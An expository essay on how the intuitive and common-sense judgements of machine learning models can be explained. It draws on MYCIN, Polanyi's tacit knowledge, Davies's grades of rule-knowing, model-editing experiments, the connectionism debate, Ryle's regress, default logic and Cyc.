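# Explaining the intuitive and common-sense judgements of machine learning models

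## Judgements that no stated rule produces

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that people wrote. Large language models, which process and produce text, are the best-known kind. They interpret figures of speech and fill in what a request leaves unsaid, mostly as a competent person would. Explaining such judgements is a problem for computer science, philosophy and law. It is difficult partly because people struggle to explain their own judgements of this kind, and partly because "explain" can mean several things.

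An intuitive judgement is one that a person or machine makes without applying a rule they have stated or could easily state.

### The idiom and the birthday cake

A model interprets the idiom "he kicked the bucket" to mean that he died, unless the context involves a real bucket. For example, if the previous sentence describes him carrying a pail across a farmyard, the model interprets the phrase literally.

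In the birthday cake case, a host tells a guest "eat anything you like" while an uncut birthday cake sits on the kitchen table. The model judges that the offer does not include the cake, although "anything" literally covers it.

Almost any fluent speaker of English would give the same two answers immediately, but would take longer to state the rule behind each one. "The phrase means 'died' unless the text mentions a bucket" fails for "The farmer kicked the bucket last spring and left forty milk buckets to his son." "Leave whatever is uncut" would wrongly forbid a loaf that the host has put out beside a bread knife. "Leave the birthday cake" is wrong once the candles have been blown out and the host is handing round plates. "Leave what the host is saving" is better, but the guest still has to work out what the host is saving.

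Duncan Watts, who directs CSSLab, a computational social science group at the University of Pennsylvania, says that people are rarely forced to articulate which of their beliefs they count as common sense, or who else they think shares them. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* describes a study in which Mark Whiting and Watts measured how far people share such beliefs, using 2,046 people's ratings of 4,407 claims. Presumably, hardly anyone would disagree about the idiom or the cake.

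Current models are good at filling such gaps. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports on a building task in which some instructions were incomplete. With a speaker whose omissions a cooperative listener could fill from context, a GPT model filled them as intended in 98% of cases, a Claude model in 92.4% and a Gemini model in 88.8%. The models had no worked examples and no instructions on how to treat missing details.

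### A program that could print its rule

It was easy to explain why an older, rule-based program made a decision, because it applied rules that people had written down. Researchers at Stanford built one such program, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections. Its rule 009 reads roughly as follows in English: if the organism's gram stain (a dye test) is negative and its shape is coccus (round), there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule gives this conclusion a strength of 0.8, where 1 means certainty.

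*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program turned such rules into explanations. The builders composed every rule from a library of 60 primitive functions, each with its own template, so the program could translate any rule into English. It also recorded every goal it pursued, the rules it tried for each goal, and why a rule failed.

When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to learn that the answer would help determine the organism's category. MYCIN also listed three established facts (the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) and rule 037, which combined them with the missing fact to suggest a family of bacteria. Typing WHY again showed the next goal in the chain, which was to identify the organism. The command HOW showed where a fact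 came from. For the gram stain, MYCIN displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

The feature began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, recalls that Edward Shortliffe had added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP, and that the group then realized an English version would be useful to physicians. Because the program displayed the rule it was applying, the explanation always matched the decision. A rule-based program for the idiom case would have the same advantage. It would print "if the text contains 'kicked the bucket' and mentions no real bucket, the person died", and when it misjudged the example of the farmer's forty buckets, a reader could see exactly which clause was at fault.

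When Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he found that printing a rule still left much unexplained, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule forbids prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight. The medical reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained no record of this. When physicians were asked to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had gone through. Clancey had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but more than a decade later he thought that an accurate label would have called them representations of what three particular doctors knew.

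### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) had already described the physicians' position in *Tacit Knowing*: "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep his balance without being able to say how, even if he holds an entirely wrong theory of it. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, but any description they can give of it would usually fit millions of others. Polanyi noted that the British police had a file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and that even then the picture served only as one clue among others. Medical students can read about symptoms in a textbook, but they learn to diagnose by practising at the bedside under a teacher. Knowledge that guides what someone or something does, although nobody states it, is usually called tacit knowledge.

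Polanyi thought that the unstated particulars could be discovered. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. He also cited experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when questioned. Anyone who knew the list could have corrected them. His point was that the subjects had the knowledge before they could give a correct account of it. He added that verbal instruction always leaves a gap that pupils have to bridge by their own intelligent effort. Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, imagined someone who learns board games by watching, starting with simple ones, and eventually masters a game without ever having learned or formulated its rules.

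This was a serious obstacle for the builders of rule-based systems, which contain only what somebody can put into words. Some engineers did try to write everyday knowledge down by hand, most famously in the Cyc project. Learning from examples avoids the difficulty, because a program can learn to tell two faces apart from enough labelled photographs, or learn an idiom from a great many sentences by people who use it correctly, without anyone stating the difference or defining the idiom. A commentary in Communications of the ACM explains the advances in machine perception in a similar way, noting that they came in areas where people have no conscious theory to pass on, and only after labelled data had become plentiful. It also warns that when a system forms its own representations from raw data, there is little reason to expect that people will be able to interpret its reasoning.

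### How a network computes and learns

Most systems that now learn in this way are neural networks, and each single step in a neural network is simple arithmetic. A language model's software first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The smallest working part of the network, a neuron, multiplies each number that reaches it by a stored number called a weight. It adds up the products, adds one more stored number (the bias), and puts the total through a simple function *f*:

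a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of *f* replaces negative totals with zero. For example, a neuron might have weights 0.5 and −3 and a bias of 1. Inputs of 2 and 0 give 2. Inputs of 2 and 1 give −1, which becomes 0, so raising the second input from 0 to 1 switches the neuron off. The result *a* is an activation, a number the network computes while processing a sentence. Activations vary from sentence to sentence, but the weights stay fixed after training.

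Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, set out the arithmetic of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Every token has a running list of numbers, *h*, and each layer adds to it twice:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

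The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons like the one above, and it processes each token separately. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "bucket" with the keys at "bucket" and at each earlier token, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the values using those shares as weights. The numbers at "bucket" can then include information from "kicked", or from "cow" and "milk" if those words came earlier. After the last layer, the network converts the final numbers into a probability for each possible next token.

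Training sets the weights, which start out random. The software runs the network on a stretch of text and looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that actually followed. The error, L = −log p, is close to zero when *p* is close to one and grows as *p* shrinks. Calculus gives the rate at which the error would change with each weight, and the software moves every weight a small step (of size η) in the direction that reduces the error:

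w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a model that continues text well. Developers then train it further, on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds usefully to requests. As Barez and colleagues put it, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. No one has to enter a rule about buckets or cakes.

Someone looking for the rule in a large model could print its weights, as MYCIN printed its rules, but would get billions of numbers like 0.5 and −3. Each weight's effect depends on the activations that reach it, which depend in turn on the weights in earlier layers. The model may also use the same weights to translate French or add up a bill. Looking at whole neurons is of limited help, because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is that networks may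 use superposition, encoding many more features than their activations have dimensions, so that the features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

This is what people usually mean when they call a network a black box. They can see the input and the output, and with access to the weights they can see every number in between, but they can't tell from those numbers how the input led to the answer. Many companies also keep their models' weights secret. Publishing the weights would remove that separate obstacle, but researchers would still need to run experiments on the activations to make sense of the numbers.

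### Right, produced, relied upon

A person who asks why the model left the cake alone may be asking whether that was right, what produced the judgement, or what would justify relying on it. Discussions of explanation often conflate these questions.

One can check whether the judgement is right without knowing anything about the model, because that depends only on hosts and cakes. But a right answer reveals little about how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may carry out very different computations, one using features that hold up in new situations and the other using brittle shortcuts. One model might have learned the custom of saving the cake for the candles, and another only that the words "birthday cake" and "don't touch" tend to occur together. Both would leave the cake alone, but the second would still refuse when the host offered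 it a slice. The commentary in Communications of the ACM mentions a similar case in medicine, where surgical ink on the skin beside a harmless mole could easily mislead a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma.

Knowing what caused a judgement does not settle whether to rely on it either. A physician who read MYCIN's tetracycline rule knew exactly what had produced the advice but still had no medical reason to accept it. MYCIN's builders took this seriously because physicians bear moral and legal responsibility for acting on a recommendation. The group later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program.

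People also rely on things they cannot explain if those things have a record of success, but the record has to cover the kind of task at hand. The benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests whether models get simple tasks right every time, across repeated runs and close variants of the same question. According to the paper that introduces it, leading models can still fail at tasks that people find simple or routine. One correct answer about one cake is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer correctly about the next party.

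An explanation can even serve one purpose well while failing at another. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research has discredited that account of the cause, Clancey notes, and it remains a useful way to remember the sign. A request to explain the model's judgement about the cake could be a request for any of six things:

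- Criteria state in words what separates the cases where the cake is on offer from those where it is not, well enough for a reader to judge new cases.
- A mechanism is the set of parts and steps inside the network that turned the host's words into the judgement.
- Teaching by example presents cases until the learner makes the same judgement unaided.
- A self-report is the model's own account of why it answered as it did.
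- A justifying reason counts in favour of the judgement, whether or not it had any part in producing it.
- Legal disclosure is the information that the law obliges a company or public body to give about a system or its decisions.

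## Following a rule, knowing it tacitly, and merely fitting it

Training could have put a rule about buckets into a language model even though nobody wrote one in. Whether such a model is "not rule-based" depends on what it takes to have a rule. The philosopher Martin Davies (1990), in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks*, distinguished three grades of knowing a rule ("connectionist" was then the usual word for neural networks and theories built on them). Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies these grades to language models.

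- A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores a statement of the rule and retrieves it to work out an answer, as MYCIN did with its rules about bacteria.
- A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it stores no such statement, but some structure inside it does the rule's work in all the cases that the rule covers.
- A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers match the rule, whatever goes on inside it.

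A language model's software contains explicit rules for multiplying activations by weights and adding up the results. But those rules are about numbers, and they would be the same in a model that misread every idiom. The question is whether the model also has a rule about the phrase or the cake.

### One behaviour, many rules

Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. It conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears mean a dog. If the cats in the pictures also have slit pupils and the dogs have round ones, it conforms equally well to a rule about pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which rule fits better. Even then, the rule would only describe the network's behaviour, without identifying the part of the network responsible or helping an engineer to change it.

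Something similar happened with a real vision model that labelled pictures of horses correctly. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found in 2019 that it relied on a watermark present in every horse picture in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the model scored well on them and the problem had gone unnoticed.

In the idiom case, a model might interpret "kicked the bucket" correctly in a thousand ordinary sentences. Its answers would fit the rule that the phrase means "died" unless the text refers to a real bucket. They might equally fit the rule that it means "died" unless the text mentions farms, floors or water. The two rules give different answers for "He mopped floors for forty years and kicked the bucket a week after he retired", but such sentences are rare.

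A system also needs very little to conform to a rule. To stay upright, a cyclist has to steer so that the curvature of the path is proportional to the angle of imbalance divided by the square of the speed. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* discusses this rule and asks whether a cyclist is more like a falling stone or like a cook who follows a recipe without being conscious of it. The stone conforms to the laws of motion but knows nothing, whereas the cook knows the recipe explicitly. Davies's notion of tacit knowledge lies between the two.

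Saul Kripke (1982), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, made the problem much deeper. Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57, and now answers that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, which Kripke named "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

All her earlier sums fit both functions, so by her own past standard the right answer might have been 5. Testing her on larger numbers does not help for long, because the sceptic can always propose a function that differs from addition only for even larger numbers.

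There is a fact about what the cat-and-dog network responds to, whether that is ears, pupils or something else. Kripke's sceptic claims that there is no such fact about which rule the woman was following. Her dispositions do not settle it, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and we cannot call an answer a mistake unless we already know which rule she was following. Kripke thought the same was true of machines, because a machine can break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer intended.

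This is awkward for a trained network, because its developers intended it to use English well but had no particular intention about the phrase "kicked the bucket". The standard for reading the phrase correctly therefore has to come from the people who use it. Kripke found a similar answer in Wittgenstein, that someone counts as following a rule only within a community whose members largely agree on how to apply it. Philosophers still dispute whether Wittgenstein meant this. But if the view is right, an engineer who examines the network's internals can learn which mechanism produced a reading, and will still need English speakers to know whether the reading was correct.

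### What tacit knowledge requires

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge, and each has a technical name.

Semantic description requires that the system's inputs and outputs represent something. In the idiom case, the input is a sentence about a man and the output is a statement that he died, so a language model easily meets this condition. Budding accepts that language models meet it because words conventionally refer to things.

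The main condition is causal systematicity. Davies asks whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all the input-output pairs that share a pattern. For example, a reader takes "Grandpa kicked the bucket in March", "When did the old king kick the bucket?" and "She'll kick the bucket before she sells that house" to be about death. The model would satisfy the condition if the same internal structure led from each sentence to that reading. It would fail if it had memorised the sentences separately, even if it gave the same answers.

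Syntactic structure connects the other two. "Syntax" here means the physical properties of an input that determine what it causes, not grammar. Inputs of the same kind must share a property that lets the system recognise them and send them to the same mechanism. In the idiom case, the shared words alone cannot be that property, because a sentence about a farmer kicking a real bucket can contain the same words. The model's internal representations of the idiomatic uses must therefore share something that those of the literal uses lack.

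These conditions give Davies an answer to an objection that W. V. Quine raised in 1970 against Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers tacitly know the rules of grammar. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules guided a speaker if several sets described the speech equally well and the speaker could state none of them. Under Davies's conditions, one can test this by intervening, because altering a common factor should change every answer that depends on it, whereas altering one memorised answer should leave the others unchanged.

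Some philosophers object to calling such a structure "knowledge". A person needs the concept of a capital to know that Paris is the capital of France, but a speaker can obey a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it. Budding sets this dispute aside and keeps the word for its role in causal explanation. The term also has other uses. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* that the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

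### Why Davies said no, and Budding's reply

Davies himself denied that connectionist networks that spread each representation over many units could have tacit knowledge. In a rule-based program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs. In a connectionist network of this kind, the activation pattern for "coffee" differs somewhat between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property that all inputs about coffee share. Without one, nothing guarantees that these inputs will engage the same mechanism. The network then lacks both syntactic structure and causal systematicity.

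Budding replies that the condition is too strict. She proposes that similar inputs need only lie close together in the network's representational space. A language model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. In her view, this closeness plays the role of Davies's shared property because it leads the network to process similar inputs in similar ways.

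This proposal needs care with the idiom, because the embedding for "bucket" is the same in an obituary and in a farmyard story. Attention brings in the context only afterwards, so the closeness of the initial embeddings cannot distinguish the idiom from the literal phrase. Budding also cites findings that the vectors at various stages of processing reflect meaning, and the vectors for the two uses would have to differ in the later stages. Even close vectors may be processed differently, since a small difference in activations can switch a neuron on or off. Budding concedes that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take identical paths, and turns to experiments for indirect evidence.

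### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Her main evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how models store facts. They first looked for the activations that matter when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris". They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original values one place at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. This method, causal tracing, pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers.

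The researchers then treated such a block as a memory that takes in a key and returns a value. The key is a list of numbers that stands for the subject, which the model computes at the last token of its name (here "Tower"). The value carries what the model has stored about that subject. If W is the table of weights that turns keys into values, k₀ the key for the tower and v₁ a value that leads the model to answer "Rome", the edit has the form

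W′ = W + (v₁ − Wk₀)uᵀ, where uᵀk₀ = 1

When the edited block receives k₀, the old value cancels and the block returns v₁. For any other key k, the output changes by the same amount multiplied by uᵀk. The edit therefore carries over to prompts whose keys make uᵀk close to 1, and has almost no effect when uᵀk is close to 0. The method uses the u that disturbs other stored associations least.

After such an edit, paraphrases of the prompt also led to the new city, while facts about other subjects mostly stayed the same. In one of Budding's examples, the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, and the model then describes a walk to the tower that passes the Brandenburg Gate. These results are roughly what Davies's account predicts if the researchers have altered a common factor. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary, and concludes that at least some language models can have tacit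 knowledge.

The scores for paraphrases and for unrelated facts were high but not perfect. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and others changed answers they should have left alone, perhaps because the same neurons take part in many tasks. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious doubt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They repeated the work and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where causal tracing had located the fact. A successful edit therefore does not show that the edited part held the fact beforehand. The edit may simply override something that the network had stored elsewhere or in several layers at once.

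This evidence also doesn't directly cover the idiom. The edit depends on the subject's name, so prompts that repeat "Eiffel Tower" are presumably the easy ones. Unlike the tower's location, the meaning of "kicked the bucket" depends on context. A comparable experiment would make the idiom mean "lost his temper" in every tense and with every subject, without changing the meaning of the farmer's literal kick. Meng and colleagues did not test anything like this, though other researchers have since looked for the circuits that process idioms.

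The evidence rules out the simple view that a network must either contain written rules or store each answer separately. It supports the claim that GPT-J, the early model Budding discusses, has tacit knowledge of some facts. For the idiom and the cake, a researcher can use Davies's grades to decide what to look for, but correct answers alone show only that the model conforms to the rule.

### The dispute of the 1980s

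Davies's conditions came from a larger argument about whether minds work by rules. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) divided the mind's work between two imagined machines. The conscious rule interpreter follows verbal instructions one step at a time, as a novice does with a textbook. Science and law need knowledge in this form so that different people can use it and check each other's conclusions. The intuitive processor handles everything people do without consciously applying rules, including perception, practised movement, fluent speech and an expert's hunches.

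Smolensky rejected cognitive scientists' usual assumption that the intuitive processor also follows rules, only unconsciously. He argued that programs built on this assumption had turned out too brittle to match human experts, and that writing down the rules seemed impractical for domains such as common sense. He proposed instead that the intuitive processor is a network in which each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. For example, one model of English past tenses represented "go" by many fine features of its sound, such as roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness.

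If his hypothesis is right, an exact account of the intuitive processor would exist only at the level of the units, and any account in ordinary concepts would be incomplete, informal or approximate. In the idiom case, "it means 'died' unless there is a real bucket" would be a useful but incomplete summary of what the network does. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) similarly describes the standard connectionist view as holding that a theory of what a network can do captures an idealised part of its behaviour, but that the network does not know that theory, even tacitly. Budding's conclusion differs from this view.

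She also distinguishes two senses in which a rule might be tacit. The rule may be hard to find, though researchers with the right tools could eventually put it into words, or the structure that guides the behaviour may be impossible to describe in words even in principle. She adds that whether a structure can be described depends partly on the vocabulary, since one with no everyday name might still have a technical one. Smolensky allowed approximate descriptions, so his claim is weaker than the view that no description is possible.

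Smolensky called the case for his approach a hunch and expected a proper test to be at least a decade away. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence and an advocate of programs that reason in logic, still thought it well worth exploring whether the symbolic level is insufficient by itself, especially where intuition plays an important role (*Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, 1987).

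The strongest opposition came from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They pointed out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John." They called this systematicity. We would expect it if the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, as a sentence is built from words, and processes them according to how the parts fit together. The networks of the time had no such parts, so it would be an accident if they understood both sentences. Networks might implement a symbol-processing mind, as transistors implement a computer, but on this view they could not replace the symbols in a theory of thinking.

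Fodor and Pylyshyn give "the man kicked the bucket" as an example of an exception. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help much with understanding the idiom, and someone can understand "the man kicked over the bucket" without knowing the idiom. They compare vocabulary to a phrase book, whose entries a person can learn one at a time. Their best argument for structured symbols therefore doesn't apply to the idiom itself, though it still applies to the rest of the sentence, because anyone who knows the idiom can also understand "the girl kicked the bucket" and "nobody kicked the bucket."

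Today's language models are networks, and they can handle both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Smolensky's opponents could still say that training has produced a symbol-processing machine inside the network. The two sides can agree on all the behaviour, so only research on the mechanism can settle whether it has.

The dispute was also less about explicit rules than it often seemed. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that a symbol-processing machine can have all its rules wired in without stating them anywhere. It must store its data, such as the structure of the sentence it is analysing, as symbols, but it need not store its grammar. A program can therefore be symbolic even if it has no explicit rules that someone could print out.

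### Ryle's regress

Fodor and Pylyshyn add that some of a machine's rules have to be wired in. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had used a similar argument about people. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that to act intelligently is to consider a rule and then apply it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that every intelligent act consists in applying a rule that the person has considered beforehand.
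2. Considering a rule and applying it is itself something that a person can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. To apply the rule intelligently, the person must therefore consider a further rule about how to apply it, and another rule about that one, without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of acts before doing anything.
5. People do act intelligently.

The opening assumption must therefore be false, and some intelligent acts are not applications of a rule. *Acting Automatically* (Hertzberg, 2023) gives an everyday version of this argument. Instructions for assembling something with a screwdriver are useful only to someone who already knows what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If that knowledge also consisted of instructions, the person would need to know how to apply those too.

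The birthday cake case works the same way. "Leave what the host is saving" is a good rule, but the guest has to judge what the host is saving. A second rule, "Hosts save a cake that has unlit candles on it", would help, but if the candles were in a box beside the cake, the guest would have to judge whether they were for it.

The argument assumes that every application of a rule takes judgement, which is not true of machines. When MYCIN checked whether a gram stain was negative, the computer compared one stored symbol with another. The comparison could go wrong if the hardware failed, but it could not be shrewd or foolish, and it needed no further rule. Machines cannot complete an endless series either, so a program that had to look up a rule before every lookup would never give an answer. A builder avoids this regress by wiring in the basic steps. Ryle concluded that some intelligent acts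 do not consist in applying rules, but a builder can conclude instead that a process can produce intelligent behaviour from steps that need no intelligence.

If we don't call a machine's answers intelligent, the argument doesn't apply to machines, so it gives no reason to think that a rule-based program must get the cake wrong.

The regress is still a problem when a program has to determine whether a rule's conditions hold in a particular case. MYCIN could apply its rule about round organisms because a person had looked at the organism and typed in its shape. A rule-based program for the cake could likewise apply "leave what the host is saving" if someone told it that the host was saving the cake, but that fact is most of what the guest had to work out. More rules can let the program infer that fact from others, but it then needs some way to tell from an actual kitchen, or a description of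 one, whether the conditions in those rules hold.

A trained network can do this without consulting rules about kitchens. If it has tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, the common factor operates without anything in the network having to read it and decide how to apply it. Ryle considered the reply that people know their rules implicitly and dismissed it as an evasion. He observed that a dull chess player could memorise every maxim a clever opponent had to teach and still play stupidly. His objection works against a hidden rulebook that someone must still consult well, but not obviously against a mechanism that operates without being consulted.

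Not everyone accepts that appealing to mechanisms answers Ryle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor himself admitted to being "in trouble" if it is a mistake to give mechanical answers to questions Ryle regarded as conceptual. Later philosophers have argued mainly about whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. Small, in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, thinks this misreads Ryle, who was mainly interested in how such knowledge explains what people do. On that reading, a description of the network's parts might explain how it produced the answer about the cake without explaining what makes the answer sensible.

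### Where justification stops

If some judgements do not rest on a further rule, a person who keeps asking for reasons will eventually get no more. Wittgenstein wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations* that once he has exhausted the justifications he has reached bedrock, and is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." A speaker asked why she reads "he kicked the bucket" as "he died" will soon say "that is what the phrase means", and it is hard to see what more she could offer. A dictionary only records that people use the phrase this way. She could explain where the idiom came from, but speakers who don't know its origin are just as entitled to use it.

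But "that is what the phrase means" does not justify reading the phrase as an idiom on this occasion, since "kicked the bucket" can also describe a farmer kicking his pail. To justify that, a speaker can point out that the man had been ill, that the next sentence mentions a funeral, and that nobody in the story owns a bucket. A model that answers "that is what the phrase means" has given as good a justification as a person could, but its answer doesn't show us how it arrived at the reading.

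A guest can give more reasons for leaving the cake alone: the birthday girl has not blown out the candles, the host will want everyone to see it whole, and "anything you like" was an offer of food for now. From each reason, the guest could also work out when the answer should change.

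## Common sense, context and exceptions

The right answer about the cake depends on circumstances that the host never mentions. If the party ended an hour ago, half the cake is left, and the host says "eat anything you like" while stacking the plates, the guest can take a slice. If the cake is uncut but a card beside it reads "help yourself", the guest can cut it. If it is the guest's own birthday and she is alone with the host, the cake is for her and she can start it when she likes. But if twenty friends are due at six to sing to her, she should wait unless they all cancel.

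The host uses the same words every time, and the guest interprets them using common ground, which is what both people know and can rely on without saying it. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* illustrates this with someone handing over a book. If she first writes something inside, she is probably signing it as a gift, because writing in it would be pointless if she only wanted to show it briefly. Similarly, a box of candles beside the cake makes sense if the host plans to light them later.

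### Writing the background down

John McCarthy proposed in 1959 that a program could store this background as sentences of logic. His paper *Programs with Common Sense* described an "advice taker", which people would improve by telling it facts. It would have common sense if it could deduce for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knew. In his example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport, and the program should deduce that he can walk to his car and drive there.

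Two decades later, *Circumscription* described what McCarthy called the qualification problem, which had arisen immediately. A rule that a rowboat can carry people across a river needs qualifications, because the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken and must fit each other. Anyone can keep adding such conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and still think of another.

He illustrated it with an old puzzle, in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two. A dunce proposes walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When the puzzle-setter excludes bridges, the dunce suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. On hearing the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. Each objection is consistent with the puzzle as stated, so logic alone can't rule it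 out.

McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal way of jumping to conclusions. The program has a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and it assumes that nothing does unless this follows from the facts it has. If nothing in the facts implies a leak, it concludes that the boat is usable. McCarthy rejected using probabilities instead, because people settle on the normal interpretation without first thinking of sea monsters or estimating how likely they are. But he acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account.

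### Default rules

Raymond Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* addresses the same problem with rules that have exceptions. Birds fly, but penguins, ostriches and fledglings don't. If a program contains "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly", it will contradict itself as soon as it is told of a penguin. Listing the exceptions inside the rule avoids the contradiction but makes the rule nearly useless, because a program that has been told only that Tweety is a bird would have to prove that she is not a penguin, not an ostrich and so on before it could conclude that she flies.

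Reiter's solution was a rule of the form "in the absence of any information to the contrary, assume…". In the notation that he later made standard, a default rule for the party might be:

Food(x) : Offered(x) / Offered(x)

The part before the colon, that x is food in the kitchen, must already be among the program's facts. The part between the colon and the slash must be consistent with all its other facts. The part after the slash is the conclusion. If the program has only the fact that the olives are food in the kitchen, nothing contradicts their being on offer, so it infers that they are. If it is then told that the host is keeping the olives for tomorrow, the rule no longer applies, and the program has to withdraw its conclusion.

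In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more, because the original proof remains valid. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and a logic without it non-monotonic. Default reasoning is non-monotonic, and Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, described its conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn.

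Defaults can also conflict. Suppose that the program has another rule for birthday cakes:

BirthdayCake(x) : ¬Offered(x) / ¬Offered(x)

The sign ¬ means "not". The cake is both food and a birthday cake. If the program applies the food rule first, it concludes that the cake is on offer, which blocks the cake rule. If it applies the cake rule first, it concludes that the cake is not on offer. In 1978 Reiter called it clearly unacceptable for the results to depend on the order of the steps. His later logic treats each outcome as a separate, consistent set of beliefs, but does not choose between them.

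*On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) proposed preferring the answer that rests on more specific knowledge. That settles this conflict correctly, because birthday cake is a specific kind of food. The rule does not help when neither category contains the other. In the standard example, a program has the defaults that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not, and these conflict for Richard Nixon, who was both. A cake with unlit candles beside a card that reads "help yourself" creates a similar conflict. A guest would resolve it by working out whether the card refers to the cake or to the sandwiches next to it, a question that neither default covers.

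### Cyc

The largest attempt to write down common sense was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes his definition of common sense as what an encyclopedia's writers would assume their readers already knew, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Lenat's staff entered such knowledge by hand in a formal language. By 2017, after well over a thousand person-years of work, Cyc had about 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules and other assertions.

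Cyc's builders handled context by dividing its knowledge into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions. Cyc could contain both the statement that vampires do not exist and the statement that Dracula is a vampire, because the two belonged to different microtheories. The approach still produced strange failures. The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes how Cyc processed a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Its knowledge base included the fact that people have no electrical parts, but Cyc inferred that "FredWhileShaving" had them, so it asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving.

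Cyc had practical uses, such as helping researchers at the Cleveland Clinic search patient records. But Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus pointed out in a 2015 review that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it contained and could do. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Language models now answer a far wider range of everyday questions than Cyc did, though Cyc, like MYCIN, could display the rules behind an answer.

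### Any fact may turn out to matter

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought such projects would fail however many facts they stored. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later writings, he argued that any fact may be relevant to a decision, and that nobody can list the relevant ones in advance. Someone betting on a horse would normally consider its age, its past results and its jockey. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might just have quarrelled with the owner, and either could decide the race. An experienced bettor who heard about the quarrel would see immediately that it mattered. A program with a fixed list of factors would ignore it, and a program that checked every stored fact for relevance might never finish.

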